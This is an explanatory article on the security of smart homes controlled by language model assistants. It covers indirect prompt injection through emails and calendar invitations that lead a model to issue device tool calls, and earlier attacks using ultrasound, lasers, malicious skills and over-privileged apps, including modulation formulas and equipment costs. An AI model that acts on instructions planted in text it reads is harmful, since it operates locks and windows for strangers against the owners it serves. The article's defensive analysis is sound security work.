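# Security of smart-home devices controlled by language model assistants

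## How a language model comes to control devices in a home

A smart-home device is a household object, such as a lamp, thermostat, shutter or door lock, that accepts commands over a network. Through the 2010s people mostly gave those commands by tapping in an app or speaking short phrases to a voice assistant. Google, Amazon and others have since moved to assistants built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives in a plausible way. In a language model assistant, the model interprets the request and chooses which actions to take, so saying "it's freezing in here" can be enough to start the heating.

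Many of these assistants also read their owners' email, calendars and notifications. Anyone who can email an owner can therefore send text to a program that can open a window in the owner's home, and the window's security depends partly on how the program handles that text.

### The parts

If a boiler has a networked controller, the controller is the device. The hub is the software or service that connects to a home's devices and passes commands to them. Examples are Google Home, Samsung's SmartThings and Home Assistant, an open-source program that people usually run on a small computer of their own. Some devices take commands directly from the hub over the home network. Many others stay connected to servers run by the company that made them, called the maker's cloud, and the hub has to send its commands there.

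The owner usually has one account with the boiler's maker and another with the hub's provider. Linking the two produces an access token, which lets the hub use the owner's account with the maker without the password. Any software that holds the token can generally use it until it expires or the owner withdraws it. The assistant then turns what the owner says into requests to the hub. It needs no password or token for the boiler because the hub already has a token.

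These connections are older than the language models that now use them. Akella (2025), in *Gemini for Home*, counted more than 800 million devices connected to Google's hub, some through makers' clouds and some through Matter, a common standard for linking devices from different companies. In October 2025 Google began opening all of them to Gemini, its language model. Makers didn't have to do anything to get basic conversational control, though Akella urged them to start testing their devices with Gemini immediately for reliability. So a language model could come to control a lock that its maker had connected years earlier for simple spoken commands, without any change to the lock.

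### From a spoken sentence to a running boiler

When an owner says "turn on the boiler", the steps from the request to the device are easiest to follow in Home Assistant, because it publishes its code and developer documentation. Gemini for Home and Amazon's Alexa+ may differ in the details.

In Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines*, a spoken command goes through four stages: wake word detection, speech to text, intent recognition and text to speech. A speaker detects the wake word, and a speech recogniser turns the speech that follows into text. A run can also start at the third stage with typed text. Either way, the language model receives the command as text at the third stage.

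Before the model does anything, the hub's software assembles the model's context, which is all the text, images or sound available to it when it decides what to do next. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, the context for a home command includes standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new sentence, and a list of tools with an explanation of how to use them. A recent fault in Gemini for Home shows why the conversation history is needed. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, reported in late November that Google had fixed a bug in which the assistant occasionally lost track of a conversation. An owner who had just switched off the living room lights could ask for them "back on" and not get them. To interpret that request, the model needs the earlier exchange in its context.

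The model can reach the home only through tools. Home Assistant's *LLM* defines the interface it offers to a language model as "a set of tools that a model can call", for instance to control devices or answer questions about the house. Each tool has a name and usually a description in ordinary prose. Owners can add tools by writing scripts, which are sequences of actions. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*, the model can call a script directly as a tool if the owner has switched on home control for that model. Home Assistant warns that the model needs a good description to identify the script and determine when to use it. The model's choice of action therefore depends on how it interprets several pieces of text, including the tool descriptions and the owner's request.

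When asked to "turn on the boiler", the model produces a tool call, a short text request in an agreed format. The request names a tool, here one for switching things on, and its arguments, here the boiler. The hub then carries out the request, since the model has no connection to the boiler.

The hub, Home Assistant, then checks the call's arguments against the tool's schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts and their types, and rejects any that do not match. The model can reach only what the owner has exposed to the assistant, and it cannot perform administrative tasks. Along with the call, the tool receives a record of the request, which includes the conversation agent that handled it, the language, and the device through which the user spoke. The record does not identify which part of the context led the model to make the call, so even when a call is valid and permitted, the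 hub cannot tell from the record who or what prompted it.

If the call passes, the hub sends the command to the boiler's controller, directly or through the maker's cloud with the access token, and the boiler starts. The tool then returns data or a notice of failure, which the hub's software adds to the context before running the model again. The model may now produce a sentence for the speaker to read out, or make another tool call. Home Assistant's sample code for developers allows up to ten such rounds per request. This loop lets the assistant handle requests like "if I have an early meeting tomorrow, set the heating for six". It also means that the result of one call, such as the text of a calendar entry, becomes part of the input the model uses to choose the next call.

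### What the model replaced

Older voice assistants had the same first and last stages but a much simpler middle one. A matching program compared the recognised sentence with a fixed list of intents, which are named actions with blanks to fill, such as "turn on" followed by the name of a device. If the sentence matched an intent, the program filled in the blank and ran the action; otherwise, the assistant replied with an apology.

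Home Assistant still ships a matcher of this kind, called Assist. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) contrasts Assist's "predetermined list of mostly home control commands" with the open-ended questions that a language model can take. By default, Assist tries each command first, and the model gets only what Assist cannot handle. Home Assistant's *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025) also describes the model as a fallback that is good at working out misheard words. On default settings, a plain "turn on the boiler" would probably never reach the model, while "it's freezing in here" might well. Google (2025) drew a similar contrast when it introduced Gemini for Home, saying that the older smart home "felt transactional, not conversational".

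In Home Assistant's built-in interface, a language model acts through intents, as the older agent does, and Home Assistant describes the two as equivalent in capabilities and reach. The model's added risk therefore comes mostly from how it selects an action. The older agent's matcher used only the sentence that somebody had just spoken or typed, so an attacker had to get the right words into that sentence. A language model uses everything in its context, which on many systems includes content from people outside the house.

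The move from older voice assistants to language model assistants is well under way in late 2026. Google has offered Gemini for Home as an early-access programme since October 2025, and the programme was still running in late November 2026. More than 3.5 million people across 20 countries and 10 languages had opted in by June 2026, according to a company email quoted by 9to5Google (2026). Google will retire its older product, Google Assistant, from home devices on 2 August 2027 (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*), leaving Gemini as the only option on its speakers and displays. Amazon (2026) reports hundreds of millions of users of "the new Alexa experiences", a figure that includes customers whatever they use Alexa for. Alexa+ is free for all Amazon Prime members (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*),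 and Amazon's newest small speaker, at $99.99, has a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats. Apple's Siri controls devices through Apple's Home app. Home Assistant users can choose among many language models, some of which run on a computer in the house. None of these figures counts the homes in which a language model can operate a lock or a heater, and that number could be much smaller than Amazon's total.

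### Instructions, data and the confused deputy

Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists home control, calendar, communication, notes, photos and tasks in the settings as services that the owner can link to the assistant. Linking these services is the point of the product for the owner. But calendar invitations contain text written by the people who send them, and when the owner asks what is on today, that text goes into the model's context.

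Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. A traditional mail program, for example, displays the body of a message and, barring a bug, never runs it. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the owner's request and the stranger's invitation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes what should come next. Developers mark where the user's turn begins or where a document starts, and they train models to give the owner's words more weight than the words of a document. These measures make the right behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it, whereas the hub's schema check rejects every badly formed argument.

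Developers also cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because the owner may want some of them followed. For example, an owner might say "set the boiler the way the plumber's email explains". Whether the model should act on a sentence in a message depends on what the owner wanted, and the model has to infer that from the same context that contains the sentence.

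Prompt injection is input crafted to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. At first the attacker was the user, who typed something to make a chatbot drop its restrictions or reveal its hidden instructions, and the damage was mostly limited to that user's own session. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks in which someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the assistant will read for the user, such as a web page or an email.

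Greshake and colleagues classified the ways an attacker can deliver injected text. The attacker can leave it on a public page for a search to find, send it by email, or trick the user into pasting it. A short first instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and if the model accepts pictures, the text can be hidden in an image. In Microsoft's Edge browser, whose sidebar let a chatbot read the current page, they found that instructions invisible to the user still affected the model. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they had built. Their most important result for home security is that injected text could control whether and how a model called other software, because an assistant uses such tool calls to switch on devices in a home. Researchers first showed this in a real home in 2025, using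 a calendar invitation.

Greshake and colleagues also argued that letting a model process untrusted text is analogous to running arbitrary code. The analogy fits the potential damage well, since injected text can in principle trigger any tool the model has. It fits the frequency of harm less well, because a computer runs a program every time, whereas a model may follow a planted instruction on one occasion and merely summarise it on the next. But they pointed out that the attack needs little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model.

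Text in an email can lead an assistant to operate a device without a request from the owner. In a harmless example, a neighbour emails the owner about a lost cat and adds a line asking any assistant that reads the message to turn on the hallway lamp. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant fetches the messages through a tool, and the neighbour's line enters the model's context with the rest. The model may report that the email contains an odd request about a lamp, or it may make a tool call to turn the lamp on. That call is identical to the one the owner's own request would have produced. The hub checks that the tool exists, the arguments are valid and the owner has given the assistant access to the lamp, then turns it on.

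In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate access rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks those rights. Here the assistant is the confused deputy. The hub carried out a valid request from software that was authorised to make it, and the access token worked as intended. The neighbour never had an account, a token or a connection to the home network, so a stronger password would not have protected the lamp.

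## 2016 to 2018: insecure devices and over-broad app permissions

Before language models controlled smart homes, a remote intruder usually needed a password, a token or a connection to the home network. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers documented several ways to get one: breaking into a device, abusing an app on the hub, and misusing the tokens that connect a home to outside services.

### Breaking into the device

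Mirai was malicious software that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016. It joined them into a botnet, a large group of machines controlled by a remote operator. Many makers shipped their products with a standard username and password, so Mirai's first version could break in by trying a list of 62 such pairs, without a sophisticated exploit.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, explains how Mirai spread, based partly on source code posted on a hacking forum. An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for typing commands to a remote machine. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from its list. If one worked, Mirai sent the address and login to a report server. A separate program then logged in, identified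 the type of system and installed a matching copy of Mirai, which began scanning for other devices. Restarting the device removed the infection but left the password unchanged, so a later scan could reinfect it.

Antonakakis and colleagues tracked Mirai's spread by monitoring a block of 4.7 million internet addresses for its connection requests, which had a quirk that made them easy to recognise. On 1 August 2016 they saw 834 devices scanning within the first minute and 64,500 infected within 20 hours. The botnet held 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September and peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a variant began exploiting a flaw in the remote-management service of some routers.

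The operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks in five months. One attack on the blog Krebs on Security reached 623 gigabits per second. Another hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter, although the attacker was probably targeting gaming networks. The operators wanted the devices' internet connections and had no evident interest in the homes where the devices were. But Antonakakis and colleagues warned that later malware could use a hijacked camera for extortion.

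Deutsche Telekom made the clearest repair, using its automatic update system to quickly patch the routers that had failed during the November attacks. Some other network operators probably acted too, since infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5% between September and February. Antonakakis and colleagues recommended that device makers use random default passwords, keep network ports closed unless needed, and provide automatic updates. They called random passwords only a first step because they expected attackers to turn to software flaws.

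Mirai could reach only devices exposed to the open internet. A Philips Hue lamp takes its commands by ZigBee, a short-range radio standard, and is supposed to ignore a request to reset it or change its controller unless the transmitter is within a few centimetres. In *IoT Goes Nuclear*, Ronen, O’Flynn and colleagues found a bug in that distance check. The lamp accepted a reset message from anywhere in radio range if the message's identifier was zero, a value the standard forbids. The lamp then disconnected from its controller, looked for a new network and joined the attackers'. In one test, the researchers flew a drone carrying cheap ZigBee boards towards an office building where they had installed five lamps. The resets began working at about 350 metres, and as the drone came closer, the lamps joined its network and blinked SOS in Morse code.

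For a worm, malware that copies itself from one machine to the next, to spread between lamps, each lamp taken over by radio must also accept new firmware, its built-in software, from its neighbour. Philips protected firmware updates with a secret key, but used the same key for every lamp of a given model. Ronen and colleagues recovered the key by measuring a lamp's power consumption while it processed updates, with equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. They could then install their own firmware, though they changed only the version name.

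Ronen and colleagues also estimated how many lamps a city would need for a worm to spread across it. If lamps stand at random over an area A and each can infect others within a distance D, the threshold is about N = 1.128 × A / (π(D/2)²). For Paris, with an area of 105 square kilometres and an assumed range of 100 metres, that gives roughly 15,000 lamps. Halving D quadruples N. Philips engineers told the researchers that the range in a dense city can be under 30 metres, and at 30 metres the formula gives about 168,000 lamps. The claim that Paris had almost certainly passed the threshold therefore looks much less secure than the takeover itself. They tested the radio takeover and the firmware installation separately, and deliberately never joined them into a working worm.

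Philips learned of the takeover bug in July 2016. Its first update, released that October, cut the range of the attack to a metre or less, which stopped it from spreading from lamp to lamp. The shared key was a separate weakness. Ronen and colleagues recommended giving each lamp a different key, or using digital signatures that a lamp can check but cannot produce.

### Apps that held more rights than they needed

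Philips could fix its lamps with an update because the fault was a programming error. The problems researchers found in Samsung's SmartThings in the same period were harder to fix because they came from how the hub granted permissions.

SmartThings let outside developers write apps, called SmartApps, that ran on its servers and controlled owners' devices. Each app requested capabilities, which were named sets of commands and readings. The lock capability, for example, covered locking, unlocking and checking whether the door was locked. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), Fernandes, Jung and Prakash tested whether this system limited apps to the rights they needed. They downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 apps in the store, and of 132 device handlers, the programs through which SmartThings communicated with each type of device. They built a tool to compare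 the rights each app held with the rights its code used.

Many apps were over-privileged, meaning they held more rights than their task needed. This was partly because each capability bundled several rights together. An app that locks the door automatically needs only the lock command, but the lock capability also gave it the unlock command. At least 276 apps (55%) had rights from such bundles that they never used.

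The way SmartThings attached apps to devices made things worse. During installation, the owner saw a list of devices that matched the app's request and picked some of them. The app then received every capability of each chosen device, including those it had not requested. An app that requested only battery levels could therefore unlock a battery-powered door lock and set its entry codes. Fernandes and colleagues found excess rights from this cause in 213 apps (43%), a low estimate because they assumed that owners had the devices with the fewest capabilities. Developers could not avoid the problem by writing better apps. Tightening the rules would also have broken features in the 68 apps that used capabilities they had never requested, such as a wake-up app that changed the colour of the lights.

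SmartThings also gave weak protection to events, the messages that devices send to report changes. An app with any access to a lock could read all of the lock's events, including newly set door codes in plain text. Apps could also forge events, and the apps that received them could not check where they came from.

Fernandes and colleagues used these weaknesses in four demonstration attacks:

- A battery monitor that had asked only for battery levels waited until the owner set a new code on a Schlage door lock. It read the code from the lock's event and sent it out by text message.
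- The researchers planted an entry code of their own in a lock. They began with a popular Android app that contained the secret identifying it to SmartThings. A user who followed a doctored link and logged in on the genuine SmartThings page would hand the attacker an access token. The matching SmartApp offered only locking and unlocking, but it held all the lock's capabilities and passed on whatever command arrived, including one to set a new code.
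- An app with no capabilities at all forged a change in the home's "mode". That stopped another app from switching lights on and off to make an empty house look occupied. The attack took one line of code.
- Another app with no capabilities forged a carbon monoxide warning, and a legitimate alarm app responded by sounding the siren.

The alarm app in the last case was a confused deputy. It had permission to use the siren. The attacker's app did not, but it could get the alarm app to sound the siren by sending a false message.

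Three of the attacks depended on an owner installing a malicious app, and a survey suggests that many would have. The researchers asked 22 SmartThings users about an imaginary battery monitor app, without mentioning security. Seventeen were interested in installing it and 20 would have let it monitor the door lock, while only three thought it could send door codes to a remote server. The sample is tiny and shows only what people said they would do. But the respondents were enthusiasts, and more than half had over six years of professional programming experience, so ordinary owners would probably not have been much warier.

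SmartThings responded mainly by checking apps more strictly. In May 2016 it announced that its staff would review the full source code of any app of the type used in the planted-code attack before owners could install it. It had also tightened its reviews generally, and said it was working on the underlying platform. It said the flaws had not affected any customers and credited its approval process for this.

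App review is a weaker protection than a limit the platform enforces. The researchers had written their battery monitor so that its code appeared to send battery levels to a charting website. After installation, the app fetched instructions from that website that determined whether it sent battery levels or door codes. A careful reviewer might notice this, but the app could not have read door codes at all if SmartThings had given battery apps access only to battery readings.

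In the forum discussion under the announcement, one member objected that owners do not understand fine-grained permissions and would have to tick dozens of boxes for an app that legitimately runs the whole house. That is a fair point about apps with broad jobs, but it is weaker for the battery monitor, because SmartThings could have held the app to the narrow access it requested without asking the owner anything more. Fernandes and colleagues also accepted that fine-grained systems are hard to use, and suggested grouping commands by risk. Turning an oven off at the wrong moment can spoil a meal, while turning it on can start a fire, so permission for one should not automatically include the other.

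Other researchers tried to avoid the usability problem. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes two such systems. When an app attempts a security-critical command, ContexIoT shows the owner the circumstances and asks whether to allow it. SmartAuth compares what an app's code does with the app's description. Neither would help if an intruder took over the hub's own software, which was a realistic risk. Cisco Talos' *Vulnerability Spotlight Multiple Vulnerabilities in Samsung SmartThings Hub* (2018) reported firmware flaws that could let an attacker run arbitrary code on the hub. Samsung fixed them with an update.

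### Tokens held by outside services

Trigger-action services connect products from different companies through rules such as "if the smoke alarm goes off, turn off the oven". One of the best known is IFTTT, short for If This Then That, which had over 11 million users and 54 million rules by 2018. To run these rules, IFTTT's cloud stores an access token for every account that its users connect. An attacker who broke into that cloud could control devices in many homes at once.

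*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) examined how much such an intruder could do by comparing the actions IFTTT offered its users with the commands its tokens permitted. IFTTT's rules for MyFox, a home security system, could arm or disarm the alarm. Someone holding the token could also stop a camera recording, switch on heaters and turn electrical devices on or off. IFTTT had deliberately left file deletion out of its options for Google Drive, but its token allowed that too. Every token in the case study was over-privileged. The researchers did not break into IFTTT, so their results show how bad a breach would be but not that one was likely.

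MyFox and IFTTT both had practical reasons for the broad tokens. MyFox offered no partial access, so IFTTT had to request full access and the user could only accept or refuse. IFTTT asked for permission once per connected service, to spare users a new prompt each time they wrote a rule, so it needed a token that covered any rule they might write later.

Fernandes and colleagues designed an alternative in which the cloud service receives a separate token for each rule. Each token permits one command with fixed settings, such as setting a thermostat to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The service must also prove that the rule's trigger occurred recently. A small program on the user's phone keeps the more powerful token and uses it to obtain the narrow ones, so the user still approves each service only once. In tests, this added less than 15 milliseconds to the time each rule took to run. The researchers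 built a working prototype, but it led to no change at IFTTT, and adoption would also have required device makers to alter their services.

### When harmless rules combine

Narrow tokens would not stop every misuse, because a home's rules also react to each other's effects. Suppose an owner has a motorised window and a rule on the hub that opens it when the living room reaches 26°C. An outside service holds a token that can control only the heater. An intruder who steals that token cannot send any command to the window, but can open it anyway:

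1. The intruder turns the heater on and leaves it running.
2. The room warms up, and the temperature sensor reports 26°C.
3. The hub applies the owner's rule and opens the window with its own rights.

The forged carbon monoxide warning worked in a similar way, but SmartThings could have rejected it by checking the origin of events. The same check would accept the temperature reading here because the reading is genuine. Reviewing apps one at a time would probably miss the problem too, since the heater and the window are connected only through the air in the room.

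Additional rules can break the chain if the owner chooses them well. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous interactions in a simulated home, with language models acting as the occupants. One of their ten safety rules switches the heater off above a temperature threshold, which they set at 32°C. That would be too late in this example, because the window opens at 26°C. Another rule keeps the window closed whenever the home is in "away" mode. That rule would protect an empty house as long as the mode was correct, but on SmartThings in 2016 any installed app could change the mode.

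The hub's permissions limit the damage an intruder can do through it, and those permissions include whatever its automatic rules can do. The planted door code is the clearest example. If the stolen token could only lock and unlock the door, the intruder would have lost access once the owner cancelled it. But the app could also set codes, so the intruder used the token to create one that would keep opening the front door even after the owner cancelled the token. The same limit applies when an intruder reaches the hub through an email that a language model reads.

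## 2017 to 2022: false commands to voice assistants

By 2017 many homes had a smart speaker, and anyone whose voice reached it could operate the devices it controlled. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reported that Google Home and Alexa speakers would not make purchases for an unfamiliar voice but would unlock a door. Google and Amazon had designed the speakers for whole households, so they treated an unknown voice as a guest's. The owner's main protection was physical, since a speaker in the living room could not normally pick up a command from a stranger in the street.

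### Commands from the television

In January 2017 a television news anchor told viewers about a six-year-old who had ordered a $162 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through Alexa. According to the technology site PhoneArena, the anchor's words accidentally made several viewers' speakers start placing the same order.

Three months later, Burger King triggered voice assistants on purpose. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) described an advertisement in which an employee looks into the camera and asks Google's assistant what a Whopper is. Google Home speakers within earshot answered from the burger's Wikipedia page. Pranksters quickly edited that page to list cyanide and toenails among the ingredients, according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*.

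Google soon stopped its speakers from answering the Burger King advertisement. They still answered a live person who asked the same question, so Google had apparently blocked the sound clip, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017). This method only works for recordings that Google already knows about. Assistants in 2026 that listen to a whole room still have trouble telling a television's voice from an owner's.

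Speakers also woke when nobody had said the wake word. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) used light sensors on the indicator lamps of 11 smart speakers to record when the lamps switched on. Two reviewers separately checked each case and discarded it if the audio contained the wake word or a related one, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa". The study also recorded whether a false trigger passed only the check in the speaker or also the one in the maker's cloud.

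### Commands carried on ultrasound

People in the room can hear a command from a television, but *DolphinAttack* (Zhang et al., 2017) made commands inaudible by shifting a recorded voice into ultrasound, which is sound above 20 kHz.

The attack relies on an imperfection in microphones. An ideal microphone produces a signal proportional to the incoming sound, so ultrasound would remain ultrasound and the device's filter would remove it. A real microphone also adds a small part proportional to the square of the sound. If s is the sound and a and b are constants of the hardware, then roughly:

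output = a·s + b·s²

The attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f and varies its strength in step with the voice recording, m(t). The transmitted sound is s = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft), and its square is:

s² = ½ · (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²) · (1 + cos(4πft))

This product includes the term m(t), which is the original voice at its original pitch. The filter removes the ultrasonic terms and passes the voice to the speech recogniser, with some distortion from m(t)².

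Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, and the attack worked on nearly all of them. With a laboratory signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, its range varied by device from 2 cm to 175 cm. An Amazon Echo accepted both its wake word and a command to open the back door from 165 cm. They counted an attempt as successful when the device transcribed every word correctly, so the result does not show whether any particular lock would have opened.

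A portable version, built from a Samsung phone and less than $3 worth of added parts, worked from up to 27 cm away. Noise also reduced the success rate. In office noise, an Apple Watch accepted every command to turn on airplane mode, but in street noise it accepted only 30% of them.

Siri was supposed to respond only to its owner's voice. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one synthetic voice, and 35 of the 89 others they tried activated it. The Echo accepted its wake word from anyone.

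*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports a similar attack that worked on an Echo from more than two metres away. Using more power extends the range only to a limited degree, because loudspeakers have the same imperfection as microphones and start to play the hidden command audibly. According to Sugawara and colleagues, a later group spread the signal over 61 loudspeakers to reduce this leakage but still reached a range of only 7.6 metres in open space.

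Makers could stop the attack by using microphones that suppress ultrasound, and an iPhone 6 Plus in the tests already resisted it well. Software can also look for traces of the conversion. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that sorted all 14 of its test recordings correctly, though 14 is a very small sample. A later system, EarArray, relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) gives its detection rate as 99%.

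### Commands carried on light

Sugawara and colleagues sent commands from much farther away by using a laser instead of sound. They varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the small hole above a smart speaker's microphone. The microphone produced the same kind of signal as it would for a voice.

To find out why, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed the laser at its parts one at a time. The strongest response came from the chip that turns the diaphragm's movement into a voltage. Light creates a current in the chip, which the circuit processes as if it came from sound. When the researchers covered the chip with opaque epoxy, light on the chip no longer had an effect, but light on the diaphragm still did. They suspect the beam makes the diaphragm vibrate.

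The researchers used a laser to send four commands, including one to open the garage door, to 17 speakers, phones and other devices. A distance counted only if the device recognised all four commands three times in a row. At 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus responded from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. An Ecobee thermostat with Alexa built in responded from 70 metres. Most of the other devices needed more power. At 60 milliwatts all 17 responded, but two of the phones did so only within 5 metres.

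The corridor tests made the attack easier because the researchers turned each device's microphone toward the beam. In a more realistic test, they stood a Google Home upright by a fourth-floor window and aimed a laser down at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. The 5-milliwatt beam went through closed double glazing and delivered the command, even though wind shook the laser.

The equipment was affordable. Three laser pointers cost $18, a device to control the laser's current about $300 and an audio amplifier $30. With a telephoto lens, this kit also reached 110 metres.

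A false command to the speaker was often enough to unlock a door or open a garage. Garage door openers often required no authentication. Some locks required a spoken PIN, but on one popular model the researchers could guess it by trying every combination.

The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and must aim carefully. The speaker's indicator lamp lights up, and the speaker answers aloud unless the attacker turns its volume down beforehand. Makers can put an opaque barrier over the microphone, or have the device compare the signals from its microphones, because a voice reaches all of them while a narrow beam reaches only one. Sugawara and colleagues warned that a wide beam might defeat that comparison. They had operated a Google Home from 10 metres away with a modified flashlight whose beam covered the whole device.

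### Voice apps with misleading names

Amazon lets outside developers write voice apps for Alexa, called "skills", and Google called its version "actions". A skill's code runs on the developer's server. An owner opens a skill by saying its name. Until April 2017, owners first had to enable each skill on their account. After Amazon dropped that requirement, a misheard name could be enough to open the wrong skill.

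Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, measured how predictably Alexa misheard words. They used 11,460 recordings of 60 Americans saying single words, 188 in all, and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9% correctly. Many errors followed no pattern, but for 24 of the words Alexa was wrong more than half the time and usually in the same way, such as transcribing "coal" as "call". An attacker could register a skill under the word Alexa mistakenly transcribes and receive requests meant for the skill the user named.

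Kumar and colleagues called this skill squatting. In a developer environment closed to the public, the attack diverted at least one request for 91.7% of the words that Alexa consistently misheard. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because a word counted even if the attack diverted only one request, and isolated words are probably harder to recognise than words in a sentence.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018) describes a variant that works even when the assistant transcribes the request correctly. Alexa and Google's assistant chose the skill whose name matched the longest part of the request. An attacker could therefore publish a skill with a real skill's name plus "please", and owners who said "please" after the real name would open the attacker's skill instead.

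Amazon and Google reviewed voice apps before publishing them. To test these reviews, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted apps that broke the companies' rules on content and privacy, and removed the offending material after approval (*Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, 2020). Google approved 148 of 381 apps. Amazon approved all 234, though it rejected 41 of them the first time, according to the project's results page (vpa-sec-lab, *Experiment Results*). Amazon told the researchers that it had since added checks.

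The reviewers had less information than the SmartThings staff of 2016, who could read an app's source code. A skill's code stayed on the developer's server, so a reviewer could only talk to the skill and see how it responded. The developer could also change the code after approval without another review. Some skills load their content while they run. McClaran et al. (2025) knew of no study of this practice before their own, *Alexa Is Dynamic Content Safe*.

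Weak review left bad skills in the store. *SkillDetective* tested 54,055 Alexa skills and found that 6,079, about 11%, broke at least one rule. Breaking a rule is different from attacking a home, though, and *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* found no systematic use of squatting among 90,194 skills. In most of the cases it did find, developers had imitated their own skills so that Alexa would open them more often.

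### A speaker that commands itself

A fake skill could trick people into giving away passwords or personal details. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that a skill could also help an attacker control smart-home devices. An Echo Dot obeyed commands played through its own loudspeaker, so an attacker only needed a way to make it play a recording, without a laser or ultrasonic transmitter.

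An attacker could send commands to the Echo in two ways. A malicious skill could tune it to an internet radio station run by the attacker, who could then send commands to many homes at once from anywhere. The owner had to open the skill first, perhaps misled by a confusing name, and developers could publish this type of skill only in the United States. The attacker could also pair a phone or laptop with the Echo over Bluetooth. Pairing took about 25 seconds near the speaker and required no PIN, and the attacker could reconnect days later. The researchers measured success rates over Bluetooth because it worked in every country.

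The Echo lowered its volume whenever it detected the wake word, so it often failed to pick up the rest of a long command. The researchers found a flaw that kept the volume up and used it to switch off the lights in one researcher's home in 14 of 15 attempts, change a linked calendar in 8 of 9, and call a number of their choice in 11 of 15. All five attempts to buy something worked, although one bought the wrong item. They did not try a door lock. Alexa sometimes asked for confirmation first, but this gave no protection because the recording could include a "yes" as well.

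The researchers also tried the attack in three volunteers' homes, using their own Echo. They paired a device without anyone noticing, then later reconnected and gave commands from outside all three homes, in two cases from 8 metres away through two walls. Everyone in the same room as the speaker heard the commands, but nobody in a non-adjacent room did. An attacker would probably have to wait until the owners were out or asleep.

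In another test, a malicious skill posed as Alexa and passed on the real assistant's answers after a delay. It captured all 41 commands the volunteers gave. The volunteers noticed the slow replies but blamed a bug, and only one restarted the speaker.

Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity. The attack has a score of 9.8 out of 10, or critical, in the public vulnerability record reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022). Amazon's rating seems to better fit what happened in the volunteers' homes, since the attacker needed either a moment alone with the speaker or an owner who opened the wrong skill. In March 2022 Amazon told the news site Threatpost that it had fixed a related problem, in which skills used long silences to keep running unnoticed. Its statement did not mention the Bluetooth route.

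### What limited these attacks

Distance was the biggest obstacle to these attacks. Ultrasound worked across a small room at best, a laser needed a clear line to the microphone, and the Bluetooth attack required an earlier visit by the attacker. Skills and television could reach distant homes, but an owner had to open the skill, and everyone watching could hear a broadcast command. Distance no longer matters when an assistant reads email and calendar invitations, because the sender can be anywhere and the owner has already linked the accounts.

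The attacker also no longer has to supply the wake word. Every spoken attack had to include it or start from a skill that the owner had opened. When the attacker puts text in a calendar invitation, the owner says the wake word when asking what is on today, and the assistant then fetches that text. However, the attacker loses control over timing, since nothing happens until the owner asks.

Owners could often catch a spoken attack by hearing the command or Alexa's reply. An instruction in an email makes no sound, and the owner may never read the whole message. The owner can still notice a window opening or an odd remark from the assistant, but the remark is a less reliable warning because the attacker's text may have influenced the model that produced it.

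The older assistants also had a fixed list of intents. The list did little to stop someone who could get a spoken command to the speaker, because it included unlocking doors, but it protected much better against text from strangers. When the pranksters edited the Whopper page, speakers across the country read out the new text but could not act on it. A language model assistant might treat a sentence on the same page as a request and make a tool call.

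## 2023 to 2026: what home hubs let a language model do

In 2023, owners of a Home Assistant hub could connect a language model to it and talk to the model, but the model could not operate anything. Models from Google and OpenAI gained control of devices in June 2024, as Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) explains. The developers first had to decide how much of the hub to open, which limited what a model could do if it made a mistake or followed a stranger's instructions.

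### The narrow interface of 2024

Other software could already reach Home Assistant in four ways. Code inside the hub used its Python objects, outside programs used two network interfaces, REST and WebSocket, and the voice assistant used intents. The developers built the model's interface on intents, which they called "our smallest API". An intent can control a device or query its state, but it cannot create an automation, manage devices or do other administrative work.

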